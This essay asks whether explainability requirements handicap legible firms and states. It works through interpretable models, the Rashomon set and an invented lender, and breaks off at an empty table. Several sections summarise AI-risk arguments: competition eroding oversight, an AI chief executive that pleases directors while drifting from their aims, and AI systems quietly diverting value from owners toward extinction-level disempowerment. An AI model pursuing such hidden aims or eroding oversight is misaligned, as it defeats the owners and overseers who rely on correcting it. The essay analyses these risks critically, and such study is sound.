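# Whether demands for explainability put legible institutions at a competitive disadvantage

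## What is a legible institution, and who demands explanations?

In artificial intelligence, explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system produced a particular result. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems, and laws, customers and managers often require reasons for their results. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether institutions that meet these requirements fall behind rivals that do not. Some writers on AI risk argue that firms and states that keep their operations understandable to people will lose to competitors that hand decisions to AI systems nobody can follow. Others reply that this understanding is worth the effort because it exposes errors and earns trust.

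The dispute concerns institutions more than software. A legible institution is a firm or state body whose decisions and workings the people responsible for it can follow, question and correct. The ability to correct is part of the definition. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a paper on building AI systems around human understanding, argues that accountability requires understanding suited to one's responsibility, access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. A branch manager who knows why the bank's software turns away good customers but can do nothing about it does not work in a legible institution, at least as far as her own job is concerned.

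An institution can be legible in this sense without every part of it being transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that the reasons people give for their decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them. Offices staffed by people stayed legible through other means, such as written rules, files, superiors who could ask questions, and penalties for abusing a position. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that the penalties do not carry over to machines, because when an AI system exercises authority, the people and organizations around it bear the consequences of its mistakes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws on administrative law, argues that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are. These claims are compatible, since an engineer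 may find a model easier to examine and correct than a stubborn official even though the model itself bears no consequences.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read how it reaches each result. Under Lipton's strict test, a person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies nearly the same test ten years later.

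*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a legible points score that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five lines, three about earlier arrests and two about age. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older takes one away. A 20-year-old with no earlier arrests therefore scores 1, which corresponds to a risk of 50.0%, while a 45-year-old with no earlier arrests scores −1, or 11.9%. Anyone can repeat the sum by hand, and anyone who thinks youth should count for less can see which line to dispute. A machine-learning algorithm chose both the lines and the points, though the score looks like something a committee drew up.

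No type of model is automatically easy to understand. Lipton points out that a linear formula with enough terms, or an unwieldy enough list of rules, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Rudin favours short models, citing the psychological finding that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two.

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to decision, even if they can see its inputs and outputs. Rudin distinguishes two reasons for this. A model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be opaque only because it is secret, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent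 Problem*, call such secrecy deliberate opacity. They think writers overstate technical opacity, since a firm can disclose a lot about even the most complex model. The difference matters a great deal for competition because a firm can end secrecy by choosing to disclose, though it loses whatever the secret was worth, while ending complexity requires changing the model itself.

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method or system to account for an opaque model's decision after it is made, without changing the model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known tools. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained, and reports which inputs weigh most in that formula. SHAP divides the model's result among the inputs, using a rule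 from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Another common form is the counterfactual explanation. Rudin gives the example of a refused loan applicant who learns that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

In the terms of *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), all of these methods explain how a model behaved but not how it functions. Such an explanation is faithful only if it also names what actually caused the decision.

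### A model, a decision, an institution

Someone who asks for transparency may want to understand a model, a single decision or a whole institution, and understanding one of these does not mean understanding the others.

People can sometimes follow a single decision even when they cannot follow the whole model that made it. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. If every path through the tree has fourteen questions, the tree has 16,384 endpoints, too many for anyone to hold in mind. But each applicant faces only fourteen questions, which a clerk could read out over the telephone. Lipton notes this gap between the size of a tree and the length of one path through it. An applicant who hears her fourteen answers knows why she was refused, but she learns almost nothing about how the tree treats everyone else, which she would need to know to judge whether it is fair.

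An institution can also be hard to understand even when its model is readable. A housing office might rank applicants by a points rule printed on one page, yet have nobody who can say who set the points, which of three databases supplies the number of children, why some files jump the queue, or who has the power to correct a mistake. COMPAS is a real example of a system with a problem that publishing the formula would not fix, because errors can enter through the data. The score needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in from a survey. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent).

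Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, presses the same point for newer systems, in which several models, software tools and people jointly produce one outcome. The khipu was the knotted cord on which the Inca kept records. Many cords survive, but the institution that could read them does not. Tallam's worry is that an organization may keep every log and approval and still lose the ability to read them as the story of one action. He proposes a test, which he writes as a function IC_I(e) that equals 1 when an institutional reader I can recover seven facts about an episode e from the preserved records:

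- which episode it was
- who made the request
- on whose authority the system acted
- what limits applied
- what evidence it used, left unused or could not reach
- which software actually ran
- what came of it

The reader must do this without relying on the memories of people who were there. The test is demanding, and Tallam, who works for an AI company, proposes it as a concept without measuring how many organizations would pass. It is still a usable standard, and it makes clear that a system can give a persuasive reason for its output even when nobody can establish who authorized the system to act.

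The reverse case is a well-understood delivery firm with an opaque route planner. No one at the firm can explain why the planner sends van 12 north before east. But the managers chose what the planner should minimize, they compare its routes with fuel bills and late parcels every evening, and the dispatcher can reroute a van. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defends a public-sector version of this arrangement, arguing that people can verify AI systems well enough to take responsibility for them as long as the bureaucracy's inputs (legislation) and outputs (policy outcomes) remain readable to humans.

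Examining a model's inputs and outputs is a weaker substitute for examining the model when outcomes are slow to appear or hidden. The delivery firm is a favourable case because it knows the same afternoon whether a parcel is late. A lender may wait years for a borrower to default, and it does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Legible to whom?

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that anyone who asks whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. It sorts the people around a system by role, and one of its scenarios is a loan application. An invented lender with 100,000 outstanding loans of $10,000 each, or $1 billion in total, illustrates these roles.

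Customer-facing staff need to know that they have entered the right data and what to tell the applicant. The senior employees who set the lending policy need to know whether the system carries it out. Directors need the details of any one loan less than they need to know where losses are concentrated and who may change the model. The regulator and the ombudsman get involved later and work from records. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and what would change the decision. Past borrowers, whose repayment histories went into the model, may want to know what the lender does with their data.

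The public is also an audience for explanations, even though most of its members will never apply. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people recognize power as rightful partly because they receive reasons they can understand, and that without such reasons even accurate outcomes look arbitrary. His claim is about those who govern, so it fits a tax office better than a lender whose customers can go elsewhere.

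These readers want different things, including some that other readers would rather they didn't have. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant who understands the score well may learn to game it. Cofone and Strandburg include competitors in the audience because they can copy what a firm discloses. They conclude that disclosure need not be all or nothing. The lender could show the regulator its whole model, tell each rejected applicant why she was refused, and publish its error rates, without showing its rivals anything more. An institution can therefore be legible to those responsible for it and still keep a fair amount of commercial information secret, which leaves fewer ways for legibility to put a firm at a disadvantage.

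James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, gave "legible" an earlier meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where it describes populations that governments had made readable to themselves. A blog post on the book, *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), quotes a passage that lists the purposes as taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. Permanent surnames, censuses and land registers all served these purposes. Here the word instead describes institutions that people can read, whether those people are staff, subjects or others.

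Some of Scott's observations still hold after the reversal, including that a thing is legible only to a particular reader. His Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) describes a road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and each name gives the people who use it the information they need. An ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77" because there are several Durham Roads.

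Scott also shows that making something readable can change it. France once taxed houses by their windows and doors, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, which did lasting harm to their health. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, easy to count and manage. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the soil was depleted. An institution that simplifies its own decisions to make them readable may also lose something that the simple version leaves out. Scott's cases do not show that this must happen, because they concern officials who simplified other people's lives and could ignore the complaints.

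### Where the demands come from

An explainability demand is a requirement that a decision come with reasons a person can understand. It can come from a law, a customer, an investor, a court or a manager. The law is the most visible source. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions the right to learn the main elements of the decision. Demands also arise in court. Tomsett and colleagues point out that when a judge has consulted a risk score before setting bail, the defendant's lawyers may scrutinize that decision on appeal. Customers demand explanations too, most plainly when a refused applicant wants to know how to lower her risk score.

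Investors and insurers have money at stake in decisions they do not make. A pension fund deciding whether to buy $100 million of the invented lender's loans will want to know how the lender picked the borrowers, because a good repayment record from calm years is weak evidence of how borrowers will repay in a recession. Before setting a premium, an insurer that covers the lender against discrimination claims will ask what information the model uses.

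Demand for explanations also comes from inside institutions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organizations that use explainability techniques, found that the most common users of explanations were the people debugging the models. Rudin gives an example of why explanations are useful for this. Researchers who had trained a neural network on X-rays noticed that it was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs or bones.

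Firms also want explanations for their own use, which complicates any claim that explainability is a burden imposed by outsiders. A firm that pays for explanations to fix its own models presumably expects to benefit, and would keep paying even without regulators. The worry about competitive disadvantage applies most strongly to explanations the firm must supply beyond those it wants for itself. The interviews do not show how much additional explanation is required, and an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a customer.

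### The lender's choice

The invented lender can run its business in two ways. In the first, it scores applications with a readable model, a page of points for things like income, existing debt and missed payments. A loan officer reviews each application, sees where the points came from, and can override the model's recommendation. The model has a precedent, though the rest of the arrangement does not. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, built its scores with logistic regression, a comparatively simple statistical formula, and gave interpretability as a reason.

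The second way is full delegation, in which the lender lets an AI system decide and act without a person who understands each important decision and can overrule it. The system in this example draws on far more data than would fit on a page of points, sets the loan amount and interest rate, and pays out the money. It is opaque, so staff see only its inputs and outputs.

On a loan book of this size, one percentage point in the default rate is 1,000 loans, or $10 million if the defaulters repay nothing. If the opaque system predicts default even slightly better, the gain could pay many loan officers, but an error that nobody notices could cost just as much.

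The two arrangements differ in the model and in whether there is a reviewer, and the lender could change either one alone. It could use the readable page of points without a reviewer, or let loan officers overrule a system they cannot read. Comparing the two totals would therefore not show whether the difference came from the readable model or the loan officers' salaries.

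## What is the argument that competition selects against legibility?

The invented lender's directors may like their page of points and their loan officers, but whether they can keep them depends partly on other lenders. A rival that approves loans with an AI system has no officers to pay, so it may be able to offer lower rates and answer within seconds, and most borrowers will not ask how it decides. Several writers on AI risk expect competition to put many industries under the same pressure, even if hardly anyone wants that.

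*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim most directly. It argues that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control to AI systems, possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. The claim is about oversight rather than explanations, but it also applies to legible institutions, since people cannot correct decisions they do not oversee. The paper gives reasons to expect this disadvantage but does not estimate its size.

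### From measurable goals to natural selection

An earlier version of the argument appears in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A police force can use trial and error to reduce reported crime, which it can count, but not to prevent crime, since discouraging people from reporting would also lower the count. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects society to get better and better at hitting measurable targets by methods that people do not understand. In his account, people at first fix the bad results with better measures and extra restrictions, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for that. Some states may try to stop, but he thinks, without arguing for it, that they will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

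Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes a mechanism in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several versions of a story about a "production web". In the first version, technology companies sell software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that do not automate their decisions fall behind, so others follow. The automated firms trade mostly with each other, faster than banks run by people can handle, and switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail and learn little from what remains. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The companies stop being legible long before the story ends in human extinction.

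Another version includes something close to an explainability demand. Governments require the companies and their banks to report what they spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or lose importance. The requirement fails because companies can do business elsewhere, however informative the reports might have been.

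Critch changes the details from version to version to show that they don't matter much. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually hurry to catch up. In this analogy, a firm that pauses to understand its software will usually hurry to catch up with its competitors.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the same pressure as a form of natural selection. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks says natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. He applies this to AI systems, but it also fits firms if they differ in how closely they supervise AI, keep their habits from year to year, and grow at different rates. His history of web browsers shows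 that a losing firm can stay in the market by becoming more like its competitor. After Internet Explorer lost its users, Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

These three conditions imply only that the kinds of firm that spread faster will become more common, not that those firms will be opaque. If supervised firms made fewer expensive mistakes, the same process would favour supervision.

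Hendrycks also describes how a firm might give up supervision without ever deciding it was a bad idea. At first people check the AI's work carefully. Months or years pass with nothing to correct, and someone removes the checks to save money. The firm then gives the AI vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. This account is plausible, but the clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the lender's officers reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and found no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 100,000 loans, that would be 300 mistakes, involving $3 million.

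Kulveit and colleagues add more ordinary reasons for firms to hand over authority. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and they say AI systems carry few equivalent costs. That part of the disadvantage comes from the law, so legislators could reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in any skill that AI seems likely to take over. This matters for legibility because loan officers learn by judging loans, and a lender that stops training them may later have nobody competent to overrule the system.

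Kulveit and colleagues worry more about people outside the firm. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so today's economy is largely people making things for other people. If AI replaces workers, they argue, people lose wages and firms lose much of their reason to produce what people want. People might remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy or, in the worse outcome, AI systems might outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about culture and states.

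### The argument in five premises

None of these works sets out its reasoning as a list, but the step from "AI decides faster" to "supervised firms disappear" needs all of the following:

1. Legibility has a cost.
2. The cost is large relative to competitive margins.
3. The returns to legibility do not cover the cost, or they go to others.
4. Competition removes the institutions that pay the cost, or converts them.
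5. No binding agreement stops this.

The conclusion is that legible institutions become rare.

Premise 1 is true only if an institution must give something up to stay legible, such as accuracy, speed, secrecy or money spent on salaries. It would be false for a lender whose readable model predicted default as well as any opaque one and whose officers had to meet customers anyway.

Premise 2 depends as much on how competitive the market is as on the cost. Suppose that reviewing loans and keeping records costs the lender $2 million a year, or 0.2% of its $1 billion in loans. If the lender makes $20 million a year before this expense, it can afford it indefinitely. If competition has pushed that profit down to $1 million, the same expense puts the lender out of business.

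Premise 3 compares the cost with what the lender gets back. If the reviewers stop 200 loans a year on which the lender would have lost the full $10,000, they save it $2 million and cover their own cost. But some of the benefits go to others. An officer's explanation of a refusal might lead the applicant to pay off her credit card and become an excellent risk, and she might then borrow from another bank.

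Premise 4 holds only if customers or investors move to the cheaper firm, or managers copy it, before its hidden mistakes harm it. A reader who greatly admired Critch's post thought this was its weak point. He objected that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, although big firms can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the change.

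The conclusion fails if any one of premises 1 to 4 is false. Competition selects against legibility only if legibility has a cost that is more than trivial, is not offset by its benefits, and can be exploited by rivals. Legible institutions might still die out, but for some other reason. If premise 5 is false, the cost remains, but a binding rule imposes it on every competitor. Whether the premises hold may also vary by industry. Someone could accept all five for online advertising and reject two of them for hospitals.

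### The board that stopped checking in

The most detailed debate about these premises took place in the comments under Critch's post. Christiano found the production web puzzling because he didn't see how the shareholders could end up with nothing if each company's AI systems were trying to benefit them.

Critch answered with a story about a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first they hold regular "alignment check-ins", where the directors say what they want and the system adjusts. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may even warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all the others stopped doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle, since competitors who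 agree to slow down may be breaking it.

Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not simply explain to the board what was happening, since the approaching disaster would also be bad for the company's own aims. He considered a system clearly misaligned if it keeps the directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, or if it behaves well only under daily supervision.

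Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls accumulate. He compared 1 multiplied by itself a million times, which is still 1, with 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero. The comparison holds only if the shortfalls multiply and nobody corrects them along the way. Check-ins exist to correct them, so the argument gives boards a good reason to keep check-ins and is no evidence that boards will drop them.

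Critch's story shows how a company might stop being legible. Sensible directors could give up oversight one step at a time, even with software that never lies to them, because each step looks reasonable given what other boards are doing. As Christiano's question shows, however, speed alone does not explain Critch's ending, in which the owners lose everything. A company can make decisions as fast as its rivals and still hand over the profits when its owners ask, so Critch's ending also requires some failure of alignment.

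But Christiano's answer still leaves out the check-ins, because his well-behaved chief executive acts quickly, without daily supervision, and explains itself only when someone asks. The directors of such a company might be rich and safe, yet they would understand its operations only as well as the system's explanations allowed, and they would have few independent ways to check whether those explanations were faithful.

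Another participant suggested that the two disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the system needs only a small correction, and Critch is right to call it slightly misaligned. If it takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description fits better. An estimate would also help settle premise 2, but neither offered one.

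### How expensive is it to keep human values?

Christiano also thinks that companies and countries can preserve human values while losing very little efficiency. In his example, if other people save 99% on average and he saves 95%, his share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. A simple calculation gives a slightly smaller loss. Growth of that size takes a little over 13 doublings. If he keeps 95% of his wealth at each doubling while the others keep 99%, he ends up with about 58% of his original share, though he is thousands of times richer than when he started.

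This is a good reply to the claim that competition eliminates every institution with an inefficiency. It applies to an investor whose wealth grows a little more slowly than other people's, but less well to the lender. If borrowers compare interest rates on a website, a difference of 0.2 percentage points could send most new customers to a rival, even if it would matter little to a patient investor. The example also measures the cost of spending some of the proceeds on human purposes. Making sure people can still understand how a company earns those proceeds is a separate expense, and could be much larger.

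Critch thought that small advantages would add up. He imagined a group within one country that cares only about efficient business, grows faster than its neighbours, and forces a rival country to tolerate a similar group. Christiano kept asking why the ruthless group would win, when people with better values can also invest and want influence. Critch replied, in part, that such groups would cooperate well with each other. Christiano countered that a firm that gave away its advantages to other firms would lose to one that didn't.

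Critch could have given a better answer from his own post, at least on the narrower question of legibility. In the post, automated companies abandon human-run banks because waiting for them wastes time. If a firm's suppliers and customers all close deals in seconds, a day of human review puts it at a greater disadvantage than it did when everyone took a week. The disadvantage of being legible would then depend on how many other firms had already given up legibility.

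Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, argued that a handful of governments control most of the relevant industry and already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He thought that if their AI advisers did not lie to them about the danger, the leaders of these governments would have strong selfish reasons to make a deal with one another. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out.

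Shulman's reply is most persuasive where the stakes are highest. Leaders who would act to save their own lives may not do much about a mortgage market that nobody understands. Legibility could gradually decline a great deal before anyone powerful enough to stop it became frightened.

### Owners who prefer not to look

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, repeated the same pattern of agreement and disagreement four years later. It questions whether people would lose economic power. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax any wages AI systems did earn. Competition also gives owners no reason to hand their property to machines. The critic says an owner could compete perfectly well by letting AI systems make as much money as possible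 without oversight.

This argument may work as a defence of human wealth, at least for people who own something, but it concedes the point about legibility. The critic expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making and thinks this would be good, provided that the AI systems are aligned, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. Someone who holds this view can reject *Gradual Disempowerment* and still accept that competition will eliminate institutions that people can follow. The dispute is about whether losing those institutions would hurt anyone.

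The critic also doubts that competition would be fierce enough to make the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and states lose control themselves. They meet repeatedly, they are few enough to bargain, and aligned AI advisers could warn them. The critic estimates, in what the critic calls a guess, that scenarios in which everyone loses power although AI is aligned are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

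An owner who never checks an AI system must also have some other reason to believe that it is aligned. In trying to strengthen the opposing case, the critic imagines a world in which people must use AI systems to keep up, and the systems return a tiny benefit to their owners while diverting more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends. An owner who looks only at a rising bank balance might not notice. So zero oversight is sensible only after somebody has done enough oversight to justify it, and somebody would have to do it again for a system that keeps changing.

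Kulveit replied in the comments that someone can formally own an institution without having real power over it. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what it collected and how the money was spent, but today he has very little. Kulveit thinks AI systems in large organizations would likewise serve the organization rather than the people nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The objection is historically fair, and it weakens the suggestion that owners would become irrelevant without noticing. But the example still shows that an institution can keep acting in someone's name after he has stopped directing it.

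### Benefits that arrive late

Premise 3 is harder to judge than the others because one side of the comparison is easier to see than the other. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues more generally that people can easily count the short-term gains from efficiency but not the long-term benefits of autonomy, which it defines roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. One of its examples is free trade. American companies saved money by moving production abroad, and the country now depends on China even for parts of its military supply chains. The savings appeared in company accounts every year, but the dependence mattered little until there was a pandemic or a conflict.

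The essay is not about explainability, and its examples do not show that legibility has hidden benefits of the same size. If legibility does have such benefits, managers who can see what reviewers cost but not the losses they prevent will be tempted to dismiss the reviewers, which supports the prediction that firms will abandon oversight. But if the prevented losses are large, premise 3 is false, and dismissing the reviewers is a mistake.

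Whether that mistake hurts a firm competitively depends on timing. Suppose the lender's officers cost $2 million a year and would save it $30 million in a recession that comes every ten years. Over the decade, they would save the lender $10 million more than they cost. But if the recession comes in the tenth year, the lender must first survive nine years in which its rivals have lower costs and, as far as anyone can tell, equally good loans. A lender with patient owners could do that, but one with thin margins might close in the sixth year, before the recession in which the officers would have saved it money.

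## Do explainable models make worse decisions?

The argument's first premise is that legibility has drawbacks, and the model is the easiest place to look for one. Suppose the invented lender keeps its loan officers and only replaces its page of points with an opaque model. It makes the same number of loans but picks slightly better borrowers, so the share who default each year falls from 5.0% to 4.8%.

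Out of 100,000 loans, 4,800 now default instead of 5,000. If the lender loses half of each defaulted $10,000 loan, the 200 extra defaults under the readable model would cost it $1 million a year.

Requiring explainability worsens decisions only if the opaque model predicts better, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Garouani and colleagues report that some see a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, while others think such conflicts are uncommon in practice. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, say that people today often have to choose between readable models with limited performance and black boxes, though their project aims to remove the need to choose. Whether a black box predicts better depends largely on the kind of data.

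### An old argument about credit scores

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally requires complicated methods. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees, which he had helped to develop, an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forests, which combine many trees, predicted better, but nobody could interpret them.

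Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. He was probably thinking of linear formulas and of trees built by CART, a program from 1984. A linear formula changes the score by the same amount for every year of age, so it cannot represent a risk that falls quickly through a person's twenties and then levels off. CART uses rules of thumb to choose the questions in a tree and never searches for the best whole tree. Computers can now find short, accurate trees within minutes, even for large datasets.

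Rudin also recommends generalized additive models, which have this form:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(missed payments) + …

Each f is a curve that an analyst can plot, and the model adds up the curves' heights to produce a score. The curve for age can bend, unlike the straight line in a linear formula, but a reader can still see how much age contributed to any one score.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), objected to Breiman's argument at the time. All his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics had done equally well on the test data, and he could not improve on a single large scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman answered that this was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm, and cites two newer studies using FICO data, both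 of which she co-wrote, that also found no trade-off.

Hoadley's experience is close to the lender's situation, but it is one company's account of one dataset, and his employer sold scorecards. A network with 2,000 weights is also tiny by today's standards. A scorecard with 27 characteristics has far more than the seven or so items that Rudin has elsewhere said people can handle at once. A clerk could still add up the points and tell an applicant which lines had lowered her score, but a director could not keep the whole scorecard in mind.

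### Why a readable model may be among the good ones

Breiman himself named the phenomenon that Rudin uses against him. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a standard definition. If F is a family of models and f* is its best member, the Rashomon set is

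R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here L(f) is the model's expected loss, such as the share of cases it gets wrong, and θ is the tolerance, or how much worse than the best a model can be and still count as good. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, instead use a proportional tolerance, which admits any model whose error is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. If the best lending model misjudges 10% of borrowers and ε is 0.05, the set contains every model that misjudges 10.5% or fewer.

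Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains a readable model. Near any complicated curve there are smoother curves that make almost the same predictions. If the set is wide enough to include every curve within some distance of the complicated one, it may include one simple enough to read. Even if only 1% of the short scorecards the lender could write belong to the set, a lender that tried 500 at random would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of missing them all.

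Rudin argues that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. A problem is noisy when the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two borrowers have identical files but one loses her job. A complicated model trained on noisy data tends to learn chance patterns that do not recur, so it does worse on new cases. The analyst then has to use simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. The noise that limits every model therefore also removes much of the complicated model's advantage.

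Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods improved on logistic regression, whose readable formula also let engineers help correct the data.

The theory gives the lender a good reason to look for a readable model, but doesn't guarantee that the lender will find one. The theory requires both noise and simple models that can closely imitate complicated ones. The calculation above assumes that such models exist by setting the share of good short scorecards at 1%, but the true share could be zero.

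Somebody also has to choose the tolerance, ε. At 0.05, a model could misclassify 500 more borrowers in every 100,000 than the best model does and still belong to the set. A researcher may reasonably call the two models equally good, but a lender with thin margins may not. The reasons for refusing the same applicant may also differ between the two models.

### Can the lender see the difference?

Rudin recalls that papers in her field were once full of tables showing tiny gains for new algorithms, and that everyone found them a bit suspect. A researcher could produce such a gain by preparing the data differently for one method, or by rerunning the experiment until it gave the desired result. This is a reason to distrust small reported advantages for opaque models, but it also makes it hard to show that no small advantage exists.

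Suppose the lender tries each model on a separate group of 10,000 borrowers. If the default rates were 5.0% and 4.8%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points, three times the 0.2-point gap. With 100,000 borrowers in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.19 points, just below that gap. The lender could get a more precise answer by testing both models on the same past loans, but it knows the outcomes only for people it approved.

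So an experiment with a few thousand cases could miss a trade-off worth $1 million a year to this lender. The lender's rivals have the same problem, and one of them could switch to an opaque model to gain 0.2 points and never learn whether it had gained them. A bank with ten million loans could measure the difference easily. If opaque models do have small advantages in lending, the largest lenders are best placed to find them.

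The lender should also give both models the same information when it compares them. Its opaque system uses far more data than would fit on a one-page points scorecard, so it might predict better because of the extra data. A readable model might also gain from some of that data.

### Where no readable model comes close

Rudin accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate work on images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise in the data, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. The finer detail is therefore not random, and a complicated model can keep improving by learning it.

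This explanation works better for photographs than for text. Many different words could follow "The bank refused", so predicting text is a noisy problem by her definition. Yet large networks do it far better than any short formula. Language also seems not to meet her other condition, because no page of rules comes close to imitating a large language model.

Images and language matter to the lender because predicting default from a table is only one part of its work. It also reads payslips, answers letters, negotiates repayment plans with people who have fallen behind, and keeps records of all this for months. No existing points score can negotiate a repayment plan. A lender that insisted on readable models for these tasks would have to use people instead, which could be a much bigger disadvantage than losing 0.2 points of accuracy.

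### A language model built for inspection

Researchers have begun trying to make language models easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It extends an older design called a concept bottleneck, in which a network first translates its input into concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then calculates the result from those concepts. For example, a lender could use a network to read bank statements and mark "irregular income", then add up the applicant's points on a one-page scorecard.

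General language needs far more concepts than that. Guide Labs used software to label a huge collection of text with more than 33,000 of them, then trained Steerling to recognize them. Whenever the model chooses a word, the score of each candidate is an exact sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The unknown concepts are patterns the model learned on its own during training, and they outnumber the known concepts three to one. The residual is whatever neither group captures. A user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Steerling also retrieves similar passages from its training data, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim those passages caused the output.

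To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer imposes a small handicap that stays constant with scale. The layer makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling. They acknowledge that this overhead holds back the smallest models so much that the larger ones probably seem to improve faster than they really do. Steerling's own prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 in their best forecast from the small models.

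They also compared Steerling with other openly available models of similar size. The table gives average scores, in percent, before and after training the models to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
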